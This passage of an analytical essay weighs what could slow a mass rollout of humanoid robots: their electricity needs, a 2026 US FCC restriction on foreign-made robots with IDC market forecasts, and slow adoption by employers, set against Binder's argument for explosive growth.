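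The robots' own electricity use looks manageable. Todd estimates that a humanoid uses 0.3 kilowatts, so a billion of them running nonstop would need 300 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the world's average generation. Building the robots and running the AI that controls them would take more power, and in Binder's model electricity generation takes four years to double even when investors put as much as they can into it.

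Governments can slow the process too. On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, though companies can keep selling models it had already approved. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) gives a worst case in which the American humanoid market is 41% below its previous forecast in 2027 and 58% below in 2030. American manufacturers can't easily fill the gap, because they buy motors, actuators and batteries from China, and IDC doesn't expect them to reach mass production until the end of 2028.

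Binder argues that restrictions mostly move the expansion elsewhere, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer. IDC's forecast partly supports this. IDC expects Chinese companies to send more robots to Europe instead, while China's own market barely changes. A rule like this can therefore delay American robots by years with much less effect on the number of robots worldwide.

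Employers may also be slow to buy robots. A trial of Agility's robot Digit costs about $500,000, and the research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in full production use in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the question is whether explosive growth eventually happens, but a few years could be a large part of the gap between automating programmers' work and automating plumbers' work.
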